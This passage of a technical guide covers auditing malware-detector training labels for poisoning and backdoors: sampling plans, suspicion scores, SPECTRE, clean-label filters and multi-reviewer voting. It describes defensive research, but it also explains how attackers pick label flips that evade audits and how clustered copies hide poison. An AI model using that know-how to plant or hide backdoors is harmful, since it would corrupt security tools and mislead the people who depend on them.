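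None of these studies trained a malware detector, so it is still unknown whether the number stays fixed for malware. A cautious vendor worried about backdoors or targeted attacks would plan for a fixed number.

### Honest mistakes in the sample

Real training sets also contain ordinary labelling mistakes, which this section has ignored so far. In a collection of film reviews used by Klie and colleagues, earlier researchers had found 499 wrong labels among 24,799, or about 2%. If a million malware labels had the same error rate, a random sample of 12,000 would contain about 240 ordinary mistakes and, on average, three of the attacker's 250 files. The vendor would almost certainly find wrong labels, but it could easily correct them all without realising that some were part of an attack. It should therefore compare the wrongly labelled files with one another and look for a shared source, submission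 date or unusual feature.

Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, for checking ordinary label quality. The vendor chooses an error rate it will accept and one it will not tolerate, checks a sample from each batch, and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than a set number of errors. With rates of 1% and 3%, this took 682 checks on the film reviews. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point took between 992 and 1,993 checks, depending on the rate assumed beforehand.

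Checking labels one at a time and stopping once the answer is clear can reduce the number of checks much further. On a collection of news text with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, this took 92 checks on average, against 585 for a fixed sample. But acceptance sampling is nearly useless against a small attack, because 250 poisoned files in a million raise the error rate by only 0.025 percentage points.

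### Dividing the sample by source and class

In a stratified audit, the vendor divides its data into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can divide the data by source, using the source register, or by label, "malicious" or "benign".

The invented vendor from earlier has 10,000 files, 1,000 of them from a community malware collection. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 50 files in that collection. If the vendor spreads 300 random checks evenly over all its data, about 30 fall in the collection, and it has a 22% chance of missing the attack. If it puts half its checks there, that chance falls below 1 in 1,000. But this leaves only 150 checks for the other 9,000 files. If the attacker had poisoned 50 of those files instead, the chance of a miss would be 43%, up from 22% with evenly spread checks.

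Stratifying therefore improves detection only if the vendor knows something about which sources the attacker can write to. If the attacker can use any source and knows the vendor's plan, the vendor does best by checking the same fraction of every source, which takes as many checks as a simple random sample. The hypothetical vendor can rule out few sources, because outsiders can add files to the sources that supply 90% of its labels. Skipping the other sources would reduce the number of checks by a tenth but leave the vendor's own staff unchecked.

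Dividing the files by class can reduce the number of checks further. An attacker who wants malware to pass needs malicious files labelled "benign". If 500,000 of a million files carry that label, the vendor can look for 250 mislabelled files among them with about 6,000 checks instead of 12,000. Checking only those files would miss label spoofing, so the vendor should check fewer of the files labelled "malicious" only if it is much less worried about false alarms than about missed malware.

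A vendor that samples unevenly also has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the data when calculating the overall rate. Suppose the vendor finds 15 errors in 150 checks of the community collection and 3 in 150 checks of everything else. The raw average is 6%, but the collection supplies only a tenth of the data, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The bounds for a single group can be very loose. If 30 checks of a group find no errors, the vendor can conclude only that the group's error rate is below about 10%.

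### Finding one poisoned file and removing them all

A random sample can be large enough to reveal an attack but still miss far too many poisoned files to stop it. If 250 files in a million are poisoned and the vendor checks 12,000 at random, it finds about three and leaves about 247 in the training set.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024) tested how much removing only some of the poison helps. They planted a backdoor in image classifiers with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, then deleted a randomly chosen part of the poison and retrained from scratch. Deleting less than 80% of the poison brought no improvement. To find 80% of the poison by random checking, a vendor has to check 80% of its data, or all of it if the reviewer catches only 80% of the poisoned images they check.

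Partial removal worked better against plain mislabelling. When the researchers swapped half the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, the retrained model improved steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. They also tried repairing the trained model by weakening the parameters most closely tied to the known poison. This removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified, but it failed on the swapped labels. On one image collection, it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine percentage points.

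A vendor that finds a poisoned file should stop sampling at random and look for related ones, starting with files from the same submitter, source and date. Goel and colleagues warn that a few known examples may not be enough to find the rest when the attacker has hidden the changes well.

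## Ranking labels by suspicion and removing the worst

To find most of the poisoned files, a vendor can use software that gives every label a suspicion score. Starting with the worst-scoring files, the vendor can delete them, correct their labels or have people review them again. Most scoring methods come from research on honest mistakes, and labels an attacker has chosen can be much harder to find.

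### Four scores for ten files

The ten files below are invented. As in the earlier example, the detector measures only the percentage of a file that is compressed or encrypted, and each file is named after its percentage. File 80 is malware that an attacker has labelled "benign". File 60 is a harmless, heavily compressed installer that is correctly labelled "benign".

| File | Label | Neighbour score | Class-average score | Predicted chance of malware | Loss |
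|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | benign | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 15 | benign | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | benign | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25 | benign | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 60 | benign | 2/3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70 | malicious | 2/3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 75 | malicious | 1/3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 80 | benign (flipped) | 1 | 45 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| 85 | malicious | 1/3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 90 | malicious | 1/3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

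The neighbour score compares a file's label with the labels of the *k* files most like it:

neighbour score = (nearest neighbours with a different label) / *k*.

With *k* = 3, the nearest neighbours of file 80 are 75, 85 and either 70 or 90. All of them are labelled "malicious", so file 80 gets the highest possible score. File 70 is correctly labelled but also looks suspicious, because two of its three neighbours (60 and the flipped 80) are labelled "benign". A vendor that flags every score above one half would flag three files, only one of which has a flipped label.

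Neighbours can also hide an attack. If the attacker adds three more copies of file 80, all labelled "benign", each copy's nearest neighbours are the other copies, which share its label, so its score drops to 0. The TikTok variants in the experiment by Lan and colleagues got past a similar filter for this reason.

The class-average score compares a file with the average of each class, using the labels as they stand. Here the benign average is 35 and the malicious average is 80. The score is

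class-average score = (distance to the average of its own label) − (distance to the nearest class average).

File 80 is 45 away from the benign average and 0 away from the malicious one, so it scores 45. File 60 scores 25 − 20 = 5, and every other file is closest to its own class and scores 0. The flipped file lowers its own score by raising the benign average, which would be 26 without it. A trimmed version of the method corrects for this by dropping the fifth of each class furthest from the average and recalculating. Of the six files labelled "benign", it drops only file 80, whose score then rises to 54. Real detectors use many measurements, and the software usually compares files by the angle between their lists of measurements, but the scoring works the same way.

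A trained model supplies the third score, its loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the given label:

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the given label).

The model gives file 80 a 15% chance of being benign, so its loss is −ln 0.15 = 1.90, the highest of the ten. The table assumes that each prediction comes from a model that did not train on the file it is scoring. A model that did train on file 80 might learn its wrong label and give it a 99% chance of being benign, which would make its loss 0.01, lower than for any other file.

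Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for finding honest mistakes, avoids this problem. It splits the data into parts, usually four, and trains a model on three of them to predict the fourth, until every file has a prediction from a model that never saw it. It then sets a threshold for each class *j*, which is the average probability of *j* among the *n_j* files labelled *j*:

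*t_j* = (1/*n_j*) × (sum of the predicted probabilities of *j* over those files).

In the example, the threshold is 0.80 for "malicious" and 0.70 for "benign". Confident learning treats a file as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold, or to the more probable class if it reaches both thresholds. File 80 has a 0.85 probability of being malicious, so the method flags it. File 60 reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't flag it. A simpler rule that flags every file whose most probable class differs from its label would have flagged File 60 too.

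The counts also give an estimate of the number of wrong labels. Five of the six files labelled "benign" reach a threshold, and one of those five looks malicious. Scaling up to all six gives 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 wrong labels, close to the true number of 1.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions, mainly that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a file's true class. This assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. It fails when an attacker chooses which individual files to mislabel.

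### Scoring labels before the model memorises them

The risk that a model learns the wrong labels is serious in practice. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one version of the dataset, human annotators had mislabeled about 39% of the images. The researchers measured each suspicion score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

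The loss had an AUROC of 0.98 after two passes through the data, but only 0.76 after 40, when the model had learned almost all the wrong labels. The share of files whose prediction disagreed with their label was 39.5% after two passes, almost exactly the true share of wrong labels, but had fallen to 0.6% by the end. The neighbour test also got worse when it used the trained model's internal features, which are the measurements a neural network learns to compute during training.

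A vendor can therefore save the scores early in training or average them over the whole run. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such combinations on images and tables of numbers. No method did best in every test. The most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over every training pass and scored each file by the gap between the probability of the strongest rival class and that of the given label. Confident learning scores each file with a model that wasn't trained on it, but doing the same didn't consistently help other methods.

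Li and colleagues propose a different score that a vendor can compute with only the finished model. For each example, their software finds which of the model's parameters would change most in further training on the label, but ignores how much they would change. It then repeats the calculation with the label switched to the most similar other class, and flags the example if the new pattern fits better. On images, this ranked wrong labels about as well as confident learning, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97, and more of its flags were right (94% against 85%). It took 14 seconds, while the extra training for confident learning took about 23 minutes. It did worse on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72. All these tests used honest or random errors, not attacks.

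### SPECTRE and related filters

Another family of filters looks for a small, unusual group within one class, regardless of whether each label fits its example. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) assumes that a poisoned class contains a large group of clean examples and a small group of mislabelled ones. If the two groups are far enough apart in a model's internal features, the mislabelled group should stand out along the direction in which the features vary most. The filter deletes the examples furthest out in that direction.

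This fails when clean examples vary more in some other direction. In tests by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, with roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, the earlier filter deleted clean images instead and made the backdoor more effective than it was with no defence. SPECTRE, their replacement, works in five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and extract its internal features.
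2. Reduce the thousands of features to a smaller number.
3. Estimate how the clean examples normally vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and rescale the features so that this variation is equal in every direction.
4. Score each example by how far it still stands out.
5. Delete 1.5 times as many examples as the expected number of poisoned ones, then train again.

In the same tests, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every level of poisoning. But step 5 requires an estimate of the amount of poison, which a vendor doesn't have.

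SPECTRE also worked against an attack that changes only labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing which labels to flip, without putting the trigger in any training image. They tried three filters against 1,500 flipped labels in CIFAR-10. SPECTRE cut the attack success rate to 1.7%, while the earlier spectral filter left it at 79% and a clustering filter at 86%. They recommended SPECTRE to practitioners but did not report how much clean data it deletes.

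### Features that never saw the labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used the same attack to study why label checks fail. They flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, or 3%, and trained a standard image classifier on them. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. In one version, the attacker wanted the classifier to label trucks with the trigger as deer, and in the other, to label dogs with the trigger as cats. With no defence, the truck attack succeeded 99.7% of the time and the dog attack 94.7%. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by only about three percentage points, from 92.6%.

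The researchers then ran the same checks on features from four models. One was trained on the poisoned labels, as in SPECTRE's first step. Another was trained on the correct labels, which a real vendor couldn't do, because a vendor that had the correct labels wouldn't need to check for poisoning. The other two were different sizes of DINOv2, a public image model trained on images without labels.

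In the dog attack, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. It reached 0.967 on the smaller DINOv2's features and 0.995 on those of the same classifier trained on correct labels. The last result shows that a classifier can produce excellent features for this test. The poisoned model's features are poor because it trained on the labels that the vendor wants to check.

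The table shows average precision, which summarises the share of flagged images that are poisoned as the vendor works down the ranking. A random order would score about 0.03.

| Model supplying the features | Neighbour test: truck / dog attack | Trimmed class averages: truck / dog attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
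| DINOv2, smaller | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |

Changing the features made much more difference than changing the test. The poisoned model's loss did better than its features, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.76, but to catch 90% of the flipped labels by loss, a vendor would still have to delete 14,382 clean images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. With class averages on DINOv2 features, the vendor would have to delete 69 and 2,082.

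Features learned without labels help only tests that compare an example with its label. Filters that look for an unusual group need features from a model that has learned the backdoor, because the backdoor creates the group. Within the class "cat", one clustering filter had an AUROC of 0.90 on the poisoned model's features and 0.12 on DINOv2's, far worse than guessing.

It is unclear how well this would work on malware. DINOv2's features already separate pictures like those in CIFAR-10 so well that a simple neighbour vote classifies 96% of them correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the method may fail on kinds of data the public model was not trained on. A malware vendor could use measurements that don't depend on labels, such as an app's permissions, but Lan and colleagues' filter also compared apps by their measurements and failed.

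### What the filters delete

Dey and Islam deleted the images each defence flagged and retrained the classifier from scratch to measure the loss in performance. They first checked that their version of SPECTRE performed about as well as the published one. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
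| Truck as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck as deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog as cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog as cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog as cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE deleted a fifth of every class. It stopped the truck attack, but so did the class-average audit, with less than a third as many deletions. Neither stopped the dog attack. The attack doesn't account for all of the remaining 24.3%, since a model trained on correct labels also mistakes about 6% of the triggered dogs for cats.

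The class-average audit's scores have no natural cutoff, so the researchers needed another way to decide how many images to delete. They counted the images for which more than half of the 20 nearest neighbours had a different label, then deleted that many from the top of the class-average ranking. A vendor could do the same without knowing how many labels are poisoned.

The gap between the two methods also narrows if the vendor knows which class the attacker targeted, though it rarely would. In the dog attack, SPECTRE could then find 83% of the flipped labels while removing 1,739 clean images, compared with 90% and 2,082 for the class-average audit. SPECTRE is also slower because it needs a model trained on the poisoned data before it can score labels. Checking and retraining took 2.00 times as long as an ordinary training run with SPECTRE and 1.08 times as long with the class-average audit.

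Dogs and cats are harder to protect than trucks and deer because they look alike. A dog that resembles a cat can carry the label "cat" and still match most of its neighbours' labels. The researchers counted 265 such dogs in the training set, and no trucks that could pass as deer. They tested two more pairs of similar classes, and about a quarter of the attack survived in both. They tested only one pair without such images, so the evidence that audits work well on dissimilar classes is thin. Malicious and harmless programs often share features such as compression, which suggests that a vendor should expect the harder case.

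### When a better ranking gives a worse model

Researchers usually compare these methods by AUROC, which can mislead a vendor that plans to delete only the top of the list. Suppose there are 10,000 files, 100 of them poisoned, and the vendor can delete 300. Method A ranks 50 poisoned files at the top and the other 50 below 1,000 clean files. Method B ranks 300 clean files first and all 100 poisoned files straight after them. B has the higher AUROC, 0.97 against 0.95, but deleting its top 300 files removes none of the poisoned ones, while deleting A's top 300 removes half of them.

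In the dog attack, the method with the higher AUROC produced the less safe model. With DINOv2 features, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959 and class averages had 0.951. After Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with confident learning and 26% with class averages. Confident learning also had the higher AUROC on one of the other three class pairs, but class averages again produced the safer model.

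Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list and was a better guide. Class averages scored well ahead by this measure on all four pairs. Still, similar scores sometimes hid large differences in results. In the truck attack, confident learning and the neighbour test had average precision of 0.58 and 0.61, but the attack succeeded 51% of the time after confident learning and 9% after the neighbour test, possibly because some flipped labels contribute more to the backdoor than others, so the result depends on which ones the check misses as well as how many.

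The paper gives other examples in which a better ranking produced a worse model, but the differences are only two or three percentage points. Repeated runs of the same defence varied by about as much, so chance could explain these differences.

### When deleting more makes little difference

Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 documents as well as with 500, so deleting half of an attacker's poison may change little.

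Dey and Islam saw a similar effect when they compared two audits of a disguised version of the dog attack. One caught 45% of the flipped labels and the other 28%, but the attack success rates after retraining were 22% and 24%, too close to tell apart with three runs. They conclude that beyond some point, finding and deleting more poison no longer helps.

A more hopeful possibility is that the audits stopped before the point where further deletion starts to help. Both left more than half of the flipped labels in the data, and Goel and colleagues found no improvement in their backdoor experiment until they had deleted 80% of the poison. In either case, a vendor should not assume that catching half of the poison halves the risk.

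### When the attacker knows the audit

An attacker who knows how the vendor scores labels can choose flips that score low. Dey and Islam tested this by giving a simulated attacker the defender's scoring software. The class-average test, which had worked best until then, caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour test caught 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to evade directly. With the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find 579 flips that passed the class-average test but only 5 that passed the neighbour test.

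Keeping the choice of audit secret, or switching to another one, did not clearly help. When the attacker had prepared for the neighbour test, attack success was slightly higher after switching to class averages (15.8%) than after keeping the neighbour test (13.8%). When the attacker had prepared for class averages, the difference between switching and not switching was within the normal variation between runs.

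But evading the audit made the attack much less effective. Deletion lowered the success rate of the disguised attacks by only four or five percentage points, so they would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no defence. The ordinary dog attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. An audit can therefore limit an attacker even when it catches few of the flipped labels. However, the simulated attacker did not redesign the whole attack around the audit, so a more determined attacker might do better.

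### Deleting, relabelling or quarantining

A vendor can delete the flagged files, change their labels, or quarantine them, keeping them out of training until someone has better evidence. The right choice depends mainly on precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, the check flagged 278, of which 80 were poisoned and 198 were clean. We assume that only the poisoned files have wrong labels.

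Deleting all 278 flagged files removes 80 wrong labels but also loses 198 good files. Changing all 278 labels automatically is much worse, because it corrects 80 labels and makes 198 correct ones wrong, which raises the number of wrong labels from 100 to 218. With only two classes, automatic relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. With more classes, the software must also pick the correct new label. The method by Li and colleagues proposed the true class for 73% of wrong labels in the median experiment, and for as few as 39% in the worst.

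Relabelling is more attractive when people confirm the new labels. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues report in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) that further training on medical images with corrected labels reduced a model's test errors by 33.8%. This doesn't show that correcting labels works better than deleting the same images, and the wrong labels didn't come from an attack. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, but they consider relabelling a promising next step because of the limits they found.

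Deletion can do hidden damage if the clean files it removes are unusual. In the ten-file example, a vendor that deletes file 60 loses its only heavily compressed harmless program, and its detector may then block similar installers. Quarantine lets the vendor restore the file later. It suits malware especially well because antivirus engines often correct their verdicts on new files over the following weeks. A vendor can also keep training on quarantined files without their labels, which Pickler and colleagues list as a standard treatment. This would not be safe against clean-label poisoning, where the file itself is the problem.

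Whichever treatment the vendor chooses, it has to retrain the detector to find out whether the treatment worked. A useful comparison is a detector retrained after deleting the same number of files at random. In tests by Li and colleagues, deleting flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average, while random deletion changed it by less than two points in either direction. Those datasets contained many accidental labeling errors, so a vendor with a few hundred poisoned files should expect a much smaller change in clean accuracy.

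The attack success rate is harder to measure, because a vendor facing a real attack doesn't know the trigger. Researchers can measure it only because they planted the backdoor themselves. A vendor can do the same by adding a known test attack to an isolated copy of its data, running its audit and retraining the model. This shows how well the audit works against that attack, but a different one may still get through.

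### A filter for poisoned files with correct labels

None of the four label scores is designed to find clean-label poisoning. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues developed a filter for this kind of poisoning and tested it on detectors of malicious network traffic. The filter doesn't need a verified set of clean examples, which would be expensive to produce.

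The researchers first tried the existing filters on a small neural network, and the filters failed. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the spectral filter caught an average of 4.8 poisoned examples among the 1,000 it removed, when removing 1,000 at random would have caught about 5. SPECTRE often failed to finish.

Their own method assumes that the poison is somewhere among the examples labelled "benign" and that the trigger uses measurements with a strong influence on the detector. It has four steps:

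1. Train a simple model to find the most influential measurements, and keep only those. The tests kept 4 of about 1,100.
2. Group the benign examples into clusters by those measurements.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious examples, then calculate its loss on the remaining clusters. Add the clusters with the lowest loss, about 5% of the total at a time, and repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
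4. Delete the remaining clusters, or patch them by replacing their most influential measurements with values from the accepted clusters.

Step 3 works because a model that has not yet learned the backdoor should be poor at predicting the labels of poisoned examples. The table shows the results for a detector that uses boosted decision trees to recognise traffic from a network of hijacked computers. The F1 score combines precision and recall on malicious traffic, and 100% is perfect.

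| Poisoned share | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after deletion | F1 after deletion | Attack success after patching | F1 after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% | 11.0% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 9.3% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 95.3% |

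Deletion stopped the attack almost completely, while patching let through about one attempt in ten in most cases. As Severi and colleagues report, patching did less harm to the detector's ordinary performance on average, but deletion gave the higher F1 score at three of the five poisoning levels. Patching's advantage came mainly from avoiding deletion's poor results at the other two levels, 0.1% and 2%. False alarms stayed at or below 0.21% of harmless traffic with either treatment.

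The results for the neural network were much weaker. After deletion, its F1 score was 46% to 65%, too low for most practical uses, and 11% to 32% of the poisoned examples remained in the data. The filter also had trouble with a stealthier trigger that imitates normal traffic. With the decision trees, it left 31% to 65% of those poisoned examples in the data, although that attack was less effective to begin with.

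The method needs no verified examples, but it treats the largest benign cluster as clean and accepts every example labelled "malicious", so it would do nothing against label spoofing. An attacker could also build the trigger from less influential measurements, which the first step discards. The researchers expect such a trigger to weaken the attack, but they did not test this. They tested the filter on only one traffic-detection task.

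## Having people review labels a second time

A suspicion score only ranks labels. To find out whether a suspicious label is wrong, the vendor needs a second review, in which somebody judges the file again. People are good at spotting wrong labels on everyday pictures, but they do much worse when the label is right and only the content has changed. Malware is also harder for them to judge than pictures.

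### Setting up the review

Nobody should review labels they supplied, and the vendor should assign files to reviewers at random, so that a dishonest employee can't arrange to approve labels they poisoned.

Experts classify malware only somewhat more accurately than novices. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023), 38 experts and 72 novices played an online game in which they classified the same 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. They worked from reports on each program's properties and its behavior in an isolated test environment. On average, the experts got 16.1 programs right and the novices 13.7. Even the five experts with ten or more years of experience each got two or three wrong.

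Reviewers should normally judge a file without seeing its current label or anyone else's verdict. In the game, the report for one harmless program, a disk usage viewer, showed that five antivirus engines had flagged it. Of the players who looked at those flags, 23 of 28 experts still judged the file harmless, but only 20 of 61 novices did. The game had no version of this file without the flags, so some novices might have misjudged it anyway. But the engines' verdicts add no independent evidence if the same engines supplied the original label.

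*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests how easily users can get language models to give forbidden answers, includes a blind review of this kind. Without seeing either label, reviewers re-examined 84 responses that a person and software had labeled differently. They overturned the person's label in 18 cases, or 21%. The rate for undisputed labels would probably be lower.

A second review needs a way to settle disagreements. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had at least two experts independently judge each of 1,934 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. The experts disagreed on 438 pictures and discussed each one until they reached a consensus. Recording the independent answers first is important because a confident colleague can sway a discussion. A malware vendor can also send disputed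 files for a slower, fuller analysis and quarantine them in the meantime.

The vendor also has to measure how accurate its reviewers are. It can mix in test files whose true class it already knows, some of them deliberately mislabelled, without telling the reviewers which files are tests. A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 mislabelled test files has a measured recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Catching 16 of 20 gives the same recall but a wider interval, from 58% to 92%. The share of correctly labelled test files that the reviewer wrongly flags is the measured false-flag rate.

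The test files have to resemble what an attacker would submit, since even weak reviewers catch obvious malware. They should also be rare. People overlook rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, so a test in which half the labels are wrong will probably overstate reviewers' recall on real data.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine several judgments is to take the majority. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time:

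0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five reviewers, accuracy is 94.2%. The vendor can get almost the same accuracy with fewer votes by collecting them until one answer leads by a fixed margin. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) analyses this method. With a margin of two votes, the final answer is right 94.1% of the time and takes 2.9 votes on average, because easy files need only two.

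A simple majority vote counts careless and careful reviewers equally. The vendor could give better reviewers more weight, but it seems to need the true labels to know who is better, and it doesn't have them.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and each observer's reliability together. It usually starts from the majority vote and then repeats two steps:

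1. Treat the current answers as true, and use them to estimate the share of files in each class and each reviewer's error rates. A reviewer has one rate for calling malware "benign" and another for calling harmless files "malicious".
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each file belongs to each class.

For a file that three reviewers have judged, the second step calculates

score of class *k* = *π_k* × *θ_1k* × *θ_2k* × *θ_3k*.

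Here *π_k* is the share of all files in class *k*, and *θ_mk* is the probability that reviewer *m* would give the answer they gave if the file really belonged to class *k*. Dividing each class's score by the sum of the scores gives the probability that the file belongs to that class. The calculation repeats until these probabilities stop changing.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C judge 100 files and vote as follows:

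| A | B | C | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | malicious | malicious | 4 |
| malicious | malicious | benign | 6 |
| malicious | benign | malicious | 6 |
| malicious | benign | benign | 2 |
| benign | benign | benign | 82 |

By majority vote, 16 files are malicious and 84 are benign. If the majority is right, A caught all the malicious files but wrongly flagged 2 of the 84 benign ones. B and C each missed 6 of the 16 malicious files (37.5%) and flagged no benign ones.

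The second step recalculates the probability that the two files only A flagged are malicious. The score for "malicious" is 0.16 × 1 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.0225, and the score for "benign" is 0.84 × 2/84 × 1 × 1 = 0.02, so the probability is 0.0225/0.0425, or 53%. This result slightly lowers the estimated accuracy of B and C and slightly raises A's, so the probability rises to 76% in the next round and 87% in the one after, and keeps climbing towards 100%.

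The method overrules the majority because B and C often miss malware that someone else catches, while A never does. But A may have made two mistakes, and two files are weak evidence for the near-certainty the method produces.

Without any known answers, the method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers who answer "malicious" or "benign" can produce four combinations of votes. The shares of those combinations must add up to 100%, so the vendor observes only three independent numbers, but it has to estimate five, which are the share of malware and two error rates for each reviewer. With three reviewers, it observes seven independent numbers and has to estimate seven. Known answers can make up for a missing reviewer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models, but started the calculation from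 400 answers that people had supplied. The vendor could use its test files the same way.

The basic method also treats all files in a class as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance that reviewer *m* judges file *i* correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−*α_m* *β_i*)),

where *α_m* is the reviewer's ability and *β_i* is how easy the file is. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a file with an ease of 1, and only 55% of the time on a file with an ease of 0.1.

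A more serious weakness is that the method assumes reviewers' mistakes are independent for a given true class. If B and C share a misconception, their agreement makes both look reliable, and the method may give their labels more weight than a better reviewer's. Two dishonest reviewers could exploit this by coordinating their answers.

### How many poisoned images people catch

The main direct evidence on whether people can find poisoned examples comes from *META-SIFT*, by Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022). They made 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 100 images in each set, using a different attack for each set. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies, and each annotator inspected one set, so three people checked every set. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

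| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | more than 86% |

The professional annotators also wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisoned ones, so the annotators did little better than guessing on attacks that left the label correct.

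People caught about 92% of the flipped labels (275 of 300), but there were only three annotators, each with 100 flipped labels to find. The researchers also changed each label to a random other class, which must have produced many obvious errors, such as a frog labelled "truck". They argue that targeted flips are no harder for a person to catch, because people judge one image at a time. That seems doubtful when an attacker can choose the dogs that look most like cats and label them "cat".

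Zeng and colleagues point out that they used only one dataset. Its images are 32 pixels wide, which may have made some changes harder to see. On the other hand, far more people can recognise a frog than can recognise malware from a report. One image in ten was poisoned, far more than a vendor would expect, so the prevalence effect probably made the task easier than a real audit.

People also did badly in newer experiments that tested hidden changes to content. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been briefed on typical triggers did no better than chance at picking the one poisoned image out of five. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) reports that people noticed poisoned text less often when the trigger was a natural-sounding style than when it made the wording odd. In a test for *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), two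 of six doctoral students in machine learning found the one poisoned sentence among 100. None of these experiments tested flipped labels, so they are not evidence for or against the 92% figure.

### Reviewing a million labels

Suppose 1% of the labels in a training set of a million, or 10,000 labels, are flipped. A reviewer with the recall and false-flag rate from the CIFAR-10 study would catch about 9,200 of them but also flag about 90,000 correct labels, so only about 9% of the flagged labels would be wrong.

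The vendor can reduce false alarms by flagging a label only when two reviewers agree that it is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both catch a flipped label with probability 0.917², or 84%, and both wrongly flag a clean example with probability 0.0913², or 0.83%. The table compares this rule with some others.

| An example counts as suspect if flagged by | Flipped labels caught | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
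|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 9,200 | 90,000 | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers | 9,900 | 173,000 | 5% |
| Both of two reviewers | 8,400 | 8,300 | 50% |
| At least two of three reviewers | 9,800 | 23,000 | 30% |
| All of three reviewers | 7,700 | 750 | 91% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree adds about 10% to the work. The second reviewer checks only the roughly 100,000 examples that the first one flagged, which brings the total to about 1.1 million judgments.

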